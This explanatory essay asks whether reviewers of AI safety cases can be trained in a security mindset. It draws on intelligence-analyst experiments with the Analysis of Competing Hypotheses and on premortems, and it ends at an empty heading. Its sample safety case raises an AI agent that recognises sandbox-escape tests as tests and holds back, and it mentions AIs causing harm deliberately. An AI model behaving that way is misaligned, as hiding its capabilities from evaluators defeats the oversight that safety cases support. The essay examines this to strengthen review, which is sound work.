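# Can a security mindset be taught to people who review AI safety cases?

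## What reviewers of AI safety cases do, and what teaching them would mean

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and that the car industry and health care later adopted it. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have now adopted it too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing severe risks from their models.

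The developer normally writes the safety case, and someone else has to decide whether to believe it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which a reviewer examines the case before it goes to decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Here, a reviewer is anyone who judges a safety case they did not write, whether an outside auditor, a regulator or a member of the lab's own staff. It is not known whether reviewers can learn to foresee failures and to hold the right amount of confidence in their verdicts. No published study appears to have trained reviewers of AI safety cases and measured the result. The closest evidence comes from other occupations that check reasoning, such as intelligence analysis and financial auditing, and it applies to AI only by inference.

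Demand for these reviewers is about to rise. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the Trump administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The reported commitment does not mention safety cases, but an auditor judging whether a model is safe will spend much of the time judging the developer's reasons for thinking it is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had already called in *Frontier AI Auditing* for an accreditation programme with tiered certificates for AI auditors. Such a programme would require knowing which skills to certify and how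 to test for them.

### A safety case in miniature

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent work on its internal code. A very short, invented safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next six months, the agent will not cause a serious security breach while it works on the company's internal code. |
| Sub-claim A | The agent cannot break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which it runs. |
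| Evidence for A | Testers told the agent to escape in 400 separate runs. It never did. |
| Sub-claim B | A monitoring program will stop harmful code before it reaches a product. |
| Evidence for B | Staff wrote 100 pieces of harmful code, and the monitor flagged 97 of them. |
| Defeater | The agent may have recognised the escape runs as tests and held back. |

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in the case. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is unexpected wind shear at higher altitudes. They found that developers often record such doubts poorly, so a later auditor cannot tell which ones the developer considered and why it dismissed them.

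In the scheme of Buhl and colleagues, the developer bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until the developer convinces the reader otherwise. The reviewer of the miniature case therefore starts by looking for missing threats. For instance, the agent might copy a password into a request to an outside software library that it has permission to contact. That would be a serious breach even though there was no escape from the sandbox and no harmful code in any product, so both sub-claims could be true while the top claim was false.

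Each inference needs its own test. Sub-claim B is about stopping, but its evidence covers only flagging, and the case never establishes that anyone acts on a flag in time. Zero escapes in 400 independent runs is also limited evidence, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 0.75% per run. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 runs a week could escape about seven times a week. Even the 0.75% limit assumes that the test runs resemble real work, and the defeater is a reason to doubt that.

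Finally, the reviewer has to state how confident they are. A statement such as "I put the chance of no serious breach in six months at 70%" can be compared with what happens, whereas "broadly satisfied" is too vague to check. The assurance specialists Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set a higher goal in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*. They aim for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

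Real cases are harder than this one. Some run to hundreds of pages. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reading them is slow and takes considerable expertise, and most reviewers know much less about the system than its developers, who may write as if everyone shared their knowledge. Reviewers end up reconstructing an argument that the writers never fully stated, which the field calls industrial archaeology. But leaving the judgement to the developer is also risky. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) notes that confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) and conflicted incentives can weaken a case that a company writes about its own product. A reviewer who merely confirms the document adds little. Safety engineers call this outcome "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues warn that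 AI developers could fall into it.

Written procedures for review exist. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a guide to one way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, includes a step-by-step review process that T. Kelly published in 2007. A procedure can include a search for missing threats, but the reviewer still has to think of them, and this is where people usually invoke the security mindset.

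### The security mindset and the doubt that anyone can teach it

In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) describes a children's ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted a tube of ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. In his account, engineers think about how to make things work, whereas the security mindset "involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". For a reviewer of safety cases, this mindset is the habit of looking for ways a system or an argument could be made to fail, and of judging which of them matter.

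In comments on the essay, several readers objected that any good engineer thinks about failure. Pat Cahalan, another commenter, replied that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. A reviewer of AI safety cases has to consider both, since an AI system may go wrong by accident and, if it has bad goals, may also cause harm deliberately, at a time it chooses.

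Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping advanced AI under human control, took up Schneier's term in two fictional dialogues. One of them, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), includes a calculation that shows why deliberately caused failures are so different from accidental ones. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, random testing would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to construct one. A long run of clean tests is therefore much better evidence of safety against accidents than of safety against an adversary.

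Yudkowsky then divides the mindset in two. "Ordinary paranoia" is the ability to imagine attacks and block them. "Deep security", as his characters call it, is the habit of asking which assumptions the whole argument rests on and removing those it can do without. In his example, an ordinary paranoid protects a file of passwords by hiding it, then encrypting it, then hiding the key, and could go on to seven keys in seven places. The computer is still built to recover the password, so all these defenses depend on an attacker never getting it to do so. The deeper solution makes it far less important to keep the file secret. The computer stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled form that it can use to check a password but not to recover it.

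That division fits the reviewer's job well. Naming the leaked password in the miniature case is ordinary paranoia. Noticing the unstated assumption that there are only two routes to a breach is closer to deep security, and it would have exposed the gap even to a reviewer who never thought of that leak.

Schneier and Yudkowsky both doubt that a security mindset is easy to teach. Schneier had often wondered how much of it is innate, and he thought it far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking. If a few maxims were enough to teach it, Yudkowsky's security expert argues, the internet would be far more secure than it is. She describes an amateur who has invented a weak cipher and, when asked what could go wrong, answers that the encryption is so strong that a lost password would make the data unrecoverable. In her experience, people like this cannot take the side of someone who wants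 the cipher to break. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she adds that the talent is separate from general intelligence and programming ability, and that people who lack it struggle to recognise it in others. If this last point is true, a company whose staff lack the talent will struggle to choose an auditor who has it.

These are the observations of experienced people, and neither work includes any measurements. The argument from the insecure internet is also weaker than it looks, because companies ship insecure software for reasons unrelated to what their programmers can imagine. The sequel mentions one such reason, a product already behind schedule.

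Teachers have been more hopeful. Schneier wrote his essay because Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the mindset to undergraduates at the University of Washington. Kohno's students posted security reviews of everyday things, such as smart pill boxes and traffic lights, on a class blog. One student had collected her car from a dealership after giving only her last name, and worked out how a thief might do the same. For the assignment *Practicing your security mindset*, students at Carleton College submit one such observation before the midterm break and another after it, and a sentence or two is usually enough. Colin Percival replied to Schneier in *Security is Mathematics* (2008), arguing that the habit of questioning hidden assumptions is not unique to security professionals and that universities have trained people in it for centuries.

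The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The MIRI dialogue concedes that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice", and mentions an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. Yudkowsky also proposes an exercise for the deeper skill, in which you write down the story on which the system's safety rests, restate it in neutral facts, and ask whether you believe each one. For example, "nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" (a measure of how hard it is to guess) and "no attacker gets more than a trillion tries". The expert in his dialogue admits that she is "wildly guessing" that this would help. The camps still disagree about how far an ordinary student can get with practice. Interviews with security professionals can add testimony on that point but no measurement, so settling it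 requires turning the mindset into things that can be scored.

### Three skills and their scores

Threat anticipation means naming real ways a system could fail before the failures happen. Measuring it takes two scores, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real ways to fail that the reviewer named, and precision is the share of the named ones that are real. If a system has ten real ways to fail, and a reviewer lists twelve of which six are real, recall is 60% and precision is 50%. Both scores are needed because a reviewer could get high recall by listing every imaginable disaster, or perfect precision by naming one obvious danger. Calculating recall requires a complete list of the real ways to fail, which nobody has for a new AI system. Researchers can instead use older systems whose failures are on record, or invented systems whose weaknesses they designed themselves.

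Flaw detection means finding errors in what a document already says. A researcher can measure it with a planted-flaw test, in which reviewers read a document containing known errors. For example, a safety case might have 30 steps, 10 of them flawed and 20 sound. Before a course, a reviewer flags five of the flawed steps (a hit rate of 50%) and two of the sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 10%). Afterwards, the reviewer flags eight flawed steps (80%) and eleven sound ones (55%). The developer now has to answer 19 objections, fewer than half of which are right. The course has made the reviewer more suspicious, but there is little sign that it improved their judgement.

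Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency. Of all the claims to which a well-calibrated reviewer gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. The usual overall score for forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For example, a reviewer might give three systems a 90%, 70% and 20% chance of getting through a year without a serious incident. If only the first does, the squared differences between f and o are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

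Calibration on its own can mislead. Take ten systems, eight safe and two unsafe. Reviewer Ann knows that about 80% of such systems are safe, and says "80% safe" of every one. She is perfectly calibrated, and her reports are useless for deciding which two systems to hold back. Reviewer Ben says "95% safe" of the eight safe systems and "10% safe" of the two unsafe ones. His calibration is slightly worse than hers, since all of his 95% claims came true and none of his 10% claims did. Yet he has told safe from unsafe without a mistake. The Brier score catches the difference, at 0.16 for Ann and 0.004 for Ben, because it splits into parts:

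Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the outcomes are, and is 0.16 for both reviewers. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, and is zero for Ann and 0.16 for Ben. Miscalibration is zero for Ann and 0.004 for Ben. The provider of a course that taught Ann's kind of caution could truthfully advertise better calibration, even if the course did nothing to help a regulator tell those cases apart.

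The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets the line for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No reviewer will see enough outcomes to learn whether their confidence in a claim about so rare an event is well placed. Reviewers have to learn calibration from smaller predictions that can be checked sooner, such as predictions about whether a second team will get the same result from a safety test.

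### Four tests for a training study

Any study that claims to have taught these skills first needs a control group. Suppose reviewers find, on average, five of ten planted flaws before a course and seven of ten in a new document afterwards. The new document may have been easier, or the first test may have taught them what a planted flaw looks like. If similar people who skipped the course improved from five to six and a half, the course added only half a flaw. Random assignment matters too, because people who volunteer for a security course may already have a security mindset.

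The study also needs test questions with known right answers. Trainees' reports that they feel more alert prove little, and expert graders may reward anyone who has picked up the course's vocabulary. Researchers can avoid these problems by using planted flaws or forecasts that have since resolved. But they can only plant flaws they have thought of, so tests with planted flaws measure ordinary paranoia better than the ability to discover an assumption nobody had noticed.

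For AI, the most important test of this teaching is transfer, the use of a trained skill on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A student who has learned to see how a thief could collect a car may not see what is wrong with a statistical argument about a language model. The arguments in safety cases are also changing. Buhl and colleagues expect that cases for current systems can argue that the system is too weak to do catastrophic harm, and that cases for stronger systems will have to argue that the safeguards hold or that the system will not use the abilities it has. A reviewer trained only on arguments from weakness would then face a kind of argument that the course never covered.

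The remaining test is whether the training has a lasting effect. Many people do better an hour after a lesson, but an auditor needs the skill months later and under deadline. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and they want auditors to keep returning to the same company. A study that tests trainees only on the last afternoon of the course doesn't measure whether they will still have the skill by the third visit.

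## Intelligence analysts trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts do work similar to a safety case reviewer's. They read evidence that other people collected, decide which explanation it supports, and tell a decision-maker how sure they are. Their employers have spent two decades teaching them a method for this, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and researchers have compared analysts who learned it with analysts who did not.

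### Why agencies adopted structured techniques

Intelligence agencies call the working methods they teach "tradecraft." One kind of tradecraft is the structured analytic technique, a step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Richards Heuer of the CIA and others devised such techniques in the 20th century, and for years analysts could choose whether to use them.

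*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces the adoption of structured techniques to two events that critics blamed partly on intelligence failures: Al Qaeda's attacks of September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Part of the case for the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of working on Iraqi biological weapons. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required American agencies to use structured techniques, and Britain made similar reforms.

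Hardly anyone tested the techniques before agencies adopted them. According to Mandel and his co-authors, agencies chose most of them because they looked sensible and seemed certain to be better than nothing. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* calls one of them, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence for this.

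### How ACH works

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, which can stop an analyst from noticing that the facts behind a favourite explanation fit its rivals equally well. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, print the eight steps that one British agency taught:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
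2. List the relevant evidence, including the absence of things you would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Go along each row and rate how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
4. Delete the evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
5. For each hypothesis, add up the "inconsistent" ratings only. The hypothesis with the least against it is tentatively the most likely.
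6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the conclusion, and say why you rejected the alternatives.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

Step 4 would help a reviewer of safety cases. In the miniature case, a reviewer who filled in the row for the 400 test runs would see that those runs cannot be used to distinguish an agent that cannot escape from one that recognised the tests and held back.

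The trouble starts at step 5. In the usual scoring, ratings run from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent), and only the negative ones count. Mandel and colleagues give this example with two hypotheses and five items of evidence:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

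ACH prefers B, although four of the five items strongly support A and only one gives B even weak support.

The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues argue that Popper was writing about universal claims. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no single fact is likely to refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". Safety cases contain both types of claim. A single escape would refute "the agent cannot escape", but reviewers have to weigh evidence on both sides to judge whether "the monitor will catch most harmful code".

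Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, does that weighing. You multiply the probability that each hypothesis had beforehand by the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then compare the results. To apply it to the table, suppose that ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean that the item had a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% chance of turning up if the hypothesis were true. (These percentages are invented for the illustration.) If the five items are independent:

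A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066

B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.026

If A and B are the only possibilities and were equally likely at the start, the probability of A is now 0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 0.026), or about 71%. If A had only a 20% chance before any evidence, the same evidence would raise it to about 38%, and B would still be more likely. The matrix has no place for this starting probability, which is often called the base rate.

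ACH also does not define "consistent". Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against B. They differ only in how strongly an item must count against a hypothesis to score −2 rather than −1. All three score A at −5, but they score B at −6, −5 and −3, so the first prefers A, the second has a tie and the third prefers B.

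### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

These objections leave open whether the training helps in practice. Mandel, Dhami and their co-authors tested this with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average, and reported the results in the two papers already named. The researchers randomly chose 25 to take their half-day ACH course before the test and to use the technique on it. The other 25, the control group, took the course afterwards. They could work as they liked, but their instructions included some of the prompts that ACH provides, telling them to consider every hypothesis, name the most telling evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

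The task concerned a man from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which of these features the man had. For example, he was under 40, as are 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The analysts had to give the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' theorem gives the right answers, assuming the features are independent within a tribe. The last column shows the results of applying the theorem to the same figures without the population shares.

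| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Result if you ignore the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

The researchers measured each analyst's error as the average gap between the stated and the correct probabilities. The mean error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that ACH does harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 in favor of ACH to 0.11 against it.

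Nine of the 25 analysts trained in ACH named Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 in the control group who reached a conclusion. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. Both groups did better than random numbers, which had an average error of 0.33. However, writing 25% for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.13, lower than either group's average.

On one measure, half a day of training made the analysts much better at judging which evidence mattered. Analysts in both groups also rated how useful each of the 12 features was for identifying the man's tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each feature improves the chance of picking the right tribe. The average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was .68 in the ACH group and .17 in the control group.

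### Why better reading of the evidence did not produce better answers

Part of the explanation is that only three of the 25 ACH analysts used the base rates, which were the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 in the control group. As the last column of the table shows, an analyst who left out the shares would have ranked Acanda first even after reading all 12 features perfectly, although Acanda is the least likely of the four tribes. The ACH instructions didn't tell analysts to include the shares, and the method may have drawn their attention away from them.

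The scoring also lost information by turning percentages into a few coarse ratings. An analyst who recognized that a feature was useful could still end up giving it the same −1 as a much weaker one. Twenty of the 25 ACH analysts ended up with two or more tribes tied, compared with three of the 16 control analysts whose rankings the researchers could check.

Mandel and colleagues suggest a further reason, which they call speculative. In ACH, the analyst judges each piece of evidence against all the hypotheses before going on to the next. This is good practice for comparing pieces of evidence, but the analyst never has to build up the whole case for any one hypothesis. In the control group, analysts who were better at judging usefulness also tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −.42). In the ACH group there was almost no link (−.10). The researchers had not predicted this pattern,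 and each group had only 25 people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the evidence against each tribe, as step 5 of ACH requires, while 19 combined the evidence for and against. The experiment still tested the course, and an employer deciding whether to buy the training needs to know what people do after taking it. A defender could say, however, that the experiment never tested ACH as Heuer designed it. There is little reason to think that following step 5 would have helped, because it is the method's least defensible step.

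### Repairing the numbers afterwards

Much of the error came from probabilities that didn't add up, not from how the analysts read the evidence. The man belonged to exactly one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. When the researchers asked the same analysts only whether the man came from a friendly tribe or a hostile one, the two answers added up to 95% and 98% in the two groups. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when someone splits it into parts.

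A researcher can correct probabilities that don't add up to 100% after collecting the judgements. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. The method subtracts 5 points from each, which gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the nearest set of numbers that adds up to 100%. Across all 50 analysts, this adjustment cut the mean error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. The ACH group improved more because its totals had been further from 100%, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. Dividing each probability by the total is even simpler, and it reduced the error to 0.13.

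Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error again, to 0.09, which is 61% below the original figure. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few analysts, and beyond a group of three, adding one more made no significant difference.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. If you average enough random answers that each add up to 100%, you get about 25% for every tribe, which on this task is only 0.13 away from the truth. Much of the gain therefore came from cancelling out extreme answers. The analysts contributed some knowledge, since their average was better than the random one. Their ranking of the tribes also improved as the group grew, while the random ranking did not.

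In another experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*) also found that neither ACH nor a method that broke Bayes' theorem into smaller steps improved accuracy, while adjusting and averaging the probability judgments produced large gains.

This suggests that a panel reviewing a safety case could do the same with little effort. Each member would privately give probabilities for a full set of outcomes, and someone would adjust each member's probabilities to sum to 100% and then average them across the panel. This would not add outcomes that nobody listed, or protect against a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as trusting test runs that the AI system had recognised as tests.

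An organisation that keeps records of past forecasts can also adjust new ones for bias. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work by Mandel and Barnes, who found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious and that moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the bias. A company or regulator could do this for its reviewers only after it had collected enough of their predictions and the outcomes.

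### The other experiments

An older study, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. In it, 24 professionals, half of them with intelligence experience, judged a case in which the early evidence favoured one hypothesis and later evidence pointed elsewhere. The researchers measured bias by how much participants' confidence in their first hypothesis affected their interpretation of the later evidence. ACH reduced this bias among participants without intelligence experience but had no effect on the experienced analysts, partly because they were less biased to begin with. With 24 people spread over four conditions, either result could easily be due to chance.

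Critics of the tribe experiment could say that real analysts never receive exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) addressed this in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, using vaguer evidence and a larger group of 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Each participant judged how likely each of six graffiti suspects was to be a gang member or an unaffiliated street artist. The evidence came in phrases such as "likely" and "fairly reliable". Participants had already said what probability each phrase meant to them, so the researchers could work out what each person's own numbers implied about each suspect.

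In one case, the suspect is "likely" a street artist according to a background check. An informant of unknown reliability agrees, but a "completely reliable" one says that he is in a gang. Suppose that a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects the two informants to be right 55% and 95% of the time respectively. The background check makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of street artist. The first informant's report multiplies those odds by 55/45, to about 3.7 to 1. The second informant's report multiplies them by 5/95, to about 0.19 to 1, which means an 84% chance that the man is in a gang. In the paper's sample ACH matrix for this case, gang member scores −2.5 and street artist −4, so gang member is also the favoured hypothesis under ACH, but an analyst can't tell from the scores whether its probability is 55% or 95%.

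The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of the comparisons. Both groups gave answers far too close to 50%. The participants' own numbers implied answers that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, but the answers they gave (once adjusted to add up to 100%) were only 13 points away. Three of the cases were mirror images of the other three, with the labels swapped, and the ACH users were slightly less consistent across them than the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When an ACH user had rated a source as no better than a coin flip, its claim still moved the ACH scores by about a third as much as a claim from a perfect source.

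This experiment measured coherence, meaning whether people's judgements fitted together, and had no right answers to compare them with. Coherence is a less demanding standard than accuracy, so the failure to improve it is more significant. Karvetski and Mandel note that brief training can improve coherence. In an earlier study by Mandel, 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning that used tree diagrams of counts, 83% did.

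Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested whether analysts show the confirmation bias that ACH is meant to correct. They gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets ready-made matrices, designed so that each person's final choices would show which evidence they had used. About 66% had weighed the evidence for and against. Another 19% had used only supporting evidence, and 15% only opposing evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who weighed both sides responded correctly, compared with only a third of those who used opposing evidence alone. The comparison is suggestive at most, because only nine people were in that last group and the researchers had not assigned the strategies.

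Dhami and her co-authors also tested different matrix layouts on 161 people at a British university. Participants were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence was in columns, the reverse of the standard ACH matrix. The standard layout did not have this benefit. A lab that wants its reviewers to use a matrix could easily swap the rows and columns, though this is one result from a mostly student sample.

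In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), Wilcox and Mandel found seven articles on six experiments on ACH. They concluded that the technique has "little to no overall benefit on judgment quality" and may harm it, though some parts might be useful. They advise agencies not to make the technique or the training compulsory. No test of ACH appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

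The review is not fully independent, because Mandel is an author of four of the seven articles it covers. Other researchers ran three of the six experiments, but these do not make a strong case for ACH either. One is the small study by Lehner and colleagues. In another, Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In the third, Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and taught some of them ACH, while the others only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and they gave similar ratings of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

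### The defence of structured techniques

Some evidence favours ACH. An early comparison by Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 structured techniques and found moderate to strong support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. Coulthart repeated the conclusion about ACH in a 2017 article. Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted, objecting that the early studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy.

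Coulthart's own findings also count against the most distinctive part of ACH, the search for evidence that disconfirms a hypothesis. Weighing the evidence seemed to matter more, both in the literature and in a small experiment with 21 graduate students. A 2023 review agreed with Coulthart about brainstorming and devil's advocacy but found no empirical support for ACH. The case against ACH therefore doesn't extend to every structured technique, but the details of each technique matter. Coulthart found, for example, that working face to face makes people less creative, so brainstormers should probably write their lists alone before they pool them.

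*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) is a small RAND Corporation pilot study of finished intelligence reports. The minority of reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the others did. This result is more relevant to reviewers of safety cases than the results about tribes, because reviewers have to think of threats that the developer missed. But nobody assigned the techniques at random. Careful analysts may be more willing to use them, or broad questions may call for them. The researchers also didn't check whether the extra outcomes were realistic, so the reports may have gained recall at the expense of precision.

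Another argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail. A completed matrix shows a colleague which evidence the analyst considered and how they rated it, so the two can find the row on which they disagree. In safety reviews, this would help with the poor record-keeping that Gohar and colleagues found. A later reader could also benefit from knowing whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items of evidence. In the British experiment, 15 of the 25 ACH analysts checked this, compared with one of the 25 in the control group.

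An audit trail is only useful, though, if it records the reasoning that led to the conclusion. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so someone auditing those matrices would have been checking reasoning that had not produced the verdict. In the control group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could trace reached conclusions consistent with it. A lab that wants an audit trail could keep the matrix, drop the scoring rule, and make reviewers explain any gap between their ratings and their conclusion.

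A reader who annotated the 2024 review on the website Hypothesis (2024) suggests that ACH's own success may make it look less effective. If analysts now show little confirmation bias, the reason may be that Heuer's ideas have spread so widely that even the control groups had absorbed them. The experiments can't rule this out. If it is true, a new course in ACH would still add little for people who already work in the field, but newcomers might gain more, as they did in the study by Lehner and colleagues. The same reader counted intelligence analysts in only three of the six samples, which had 12, 50 and seven analysts.

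Defenders also object that the tasks were too neat because they supplied every hypothesis and all the evidence. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Their reply is reasonable for step 5, since vaguer inputs do not correct bad arithmetic. It is weaker for steps 1 and 2, in which analysts list the hypotheses and look for missing evidence. The tribe task barely tested those steps, because the instructions had already named all four tribes.

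Those steps matter most for threat anticipation. The little evidence about them comes from Kretz and colleagues' study of 27 junior engineers, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe. The engineers who used ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than those who used one of two other techniques. However, some participants in the control group already knew ACH and may have used it, so the study is weak evidence on whether ACH helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise have missed.

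## Premortem experiments

In the first step of ACH, analysts list all the possible hypotheses, but they get little help in thinking of the ones they would otherwise miss. The premortem is an exercise designed for that problem, in which people assume that a plan has already failed and then explain why. It can take less than half an hour and needs no mathematics, so it would be easy to add to a course for reviewers of safety cases. Experiments have found fairly consistently that it makes people less confident in a plan. It is harder to establish whether it helps them find real threats or makes their confidence more accurate.

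### How a premortem works

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, created the exercise more than 30 years ago. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it unwise to mention.
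4. The project manager reads out one reason, the next person reads out a different one, and they keep taking turns until the team has recorded every reason.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

McDermott (2023), who learned the method from Klein, adds practical advice. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows the failure but not its cause. People get two minutes to write down reasons for the failure, which have to be more specific than "budget, time, or management". They then get two more minutes to write down what they themselves could do to make the failure less likely.

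Klein claims that people think of more reasons for failure when they assume it has already happened. He also claims that they feel freer to voice doubts, because finding flaws is now the task and no longer looks disloyal. McDermott saw Klein demonstrate the second point at a class in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned it, hands shot up.

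One of Klein's examples concerns software for military planners. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers then revealed that they had already created a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise worked here because people in the room already knew about the problem and the solution.

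People speak freely only if they feel safe, and this can conflict with the need to keep records. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran premortems on government strategies in a small trusted group and wrote nothing down. They feared the results would leak to the press or Congress, and some participants would use the exercise to water down a plan. A safety review can't work this way, because later auditors need to know which doubts the reviewers considered. As a compromise, reviewers could record every doubt without naming who raised it.

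### Where the 30% figure comes from

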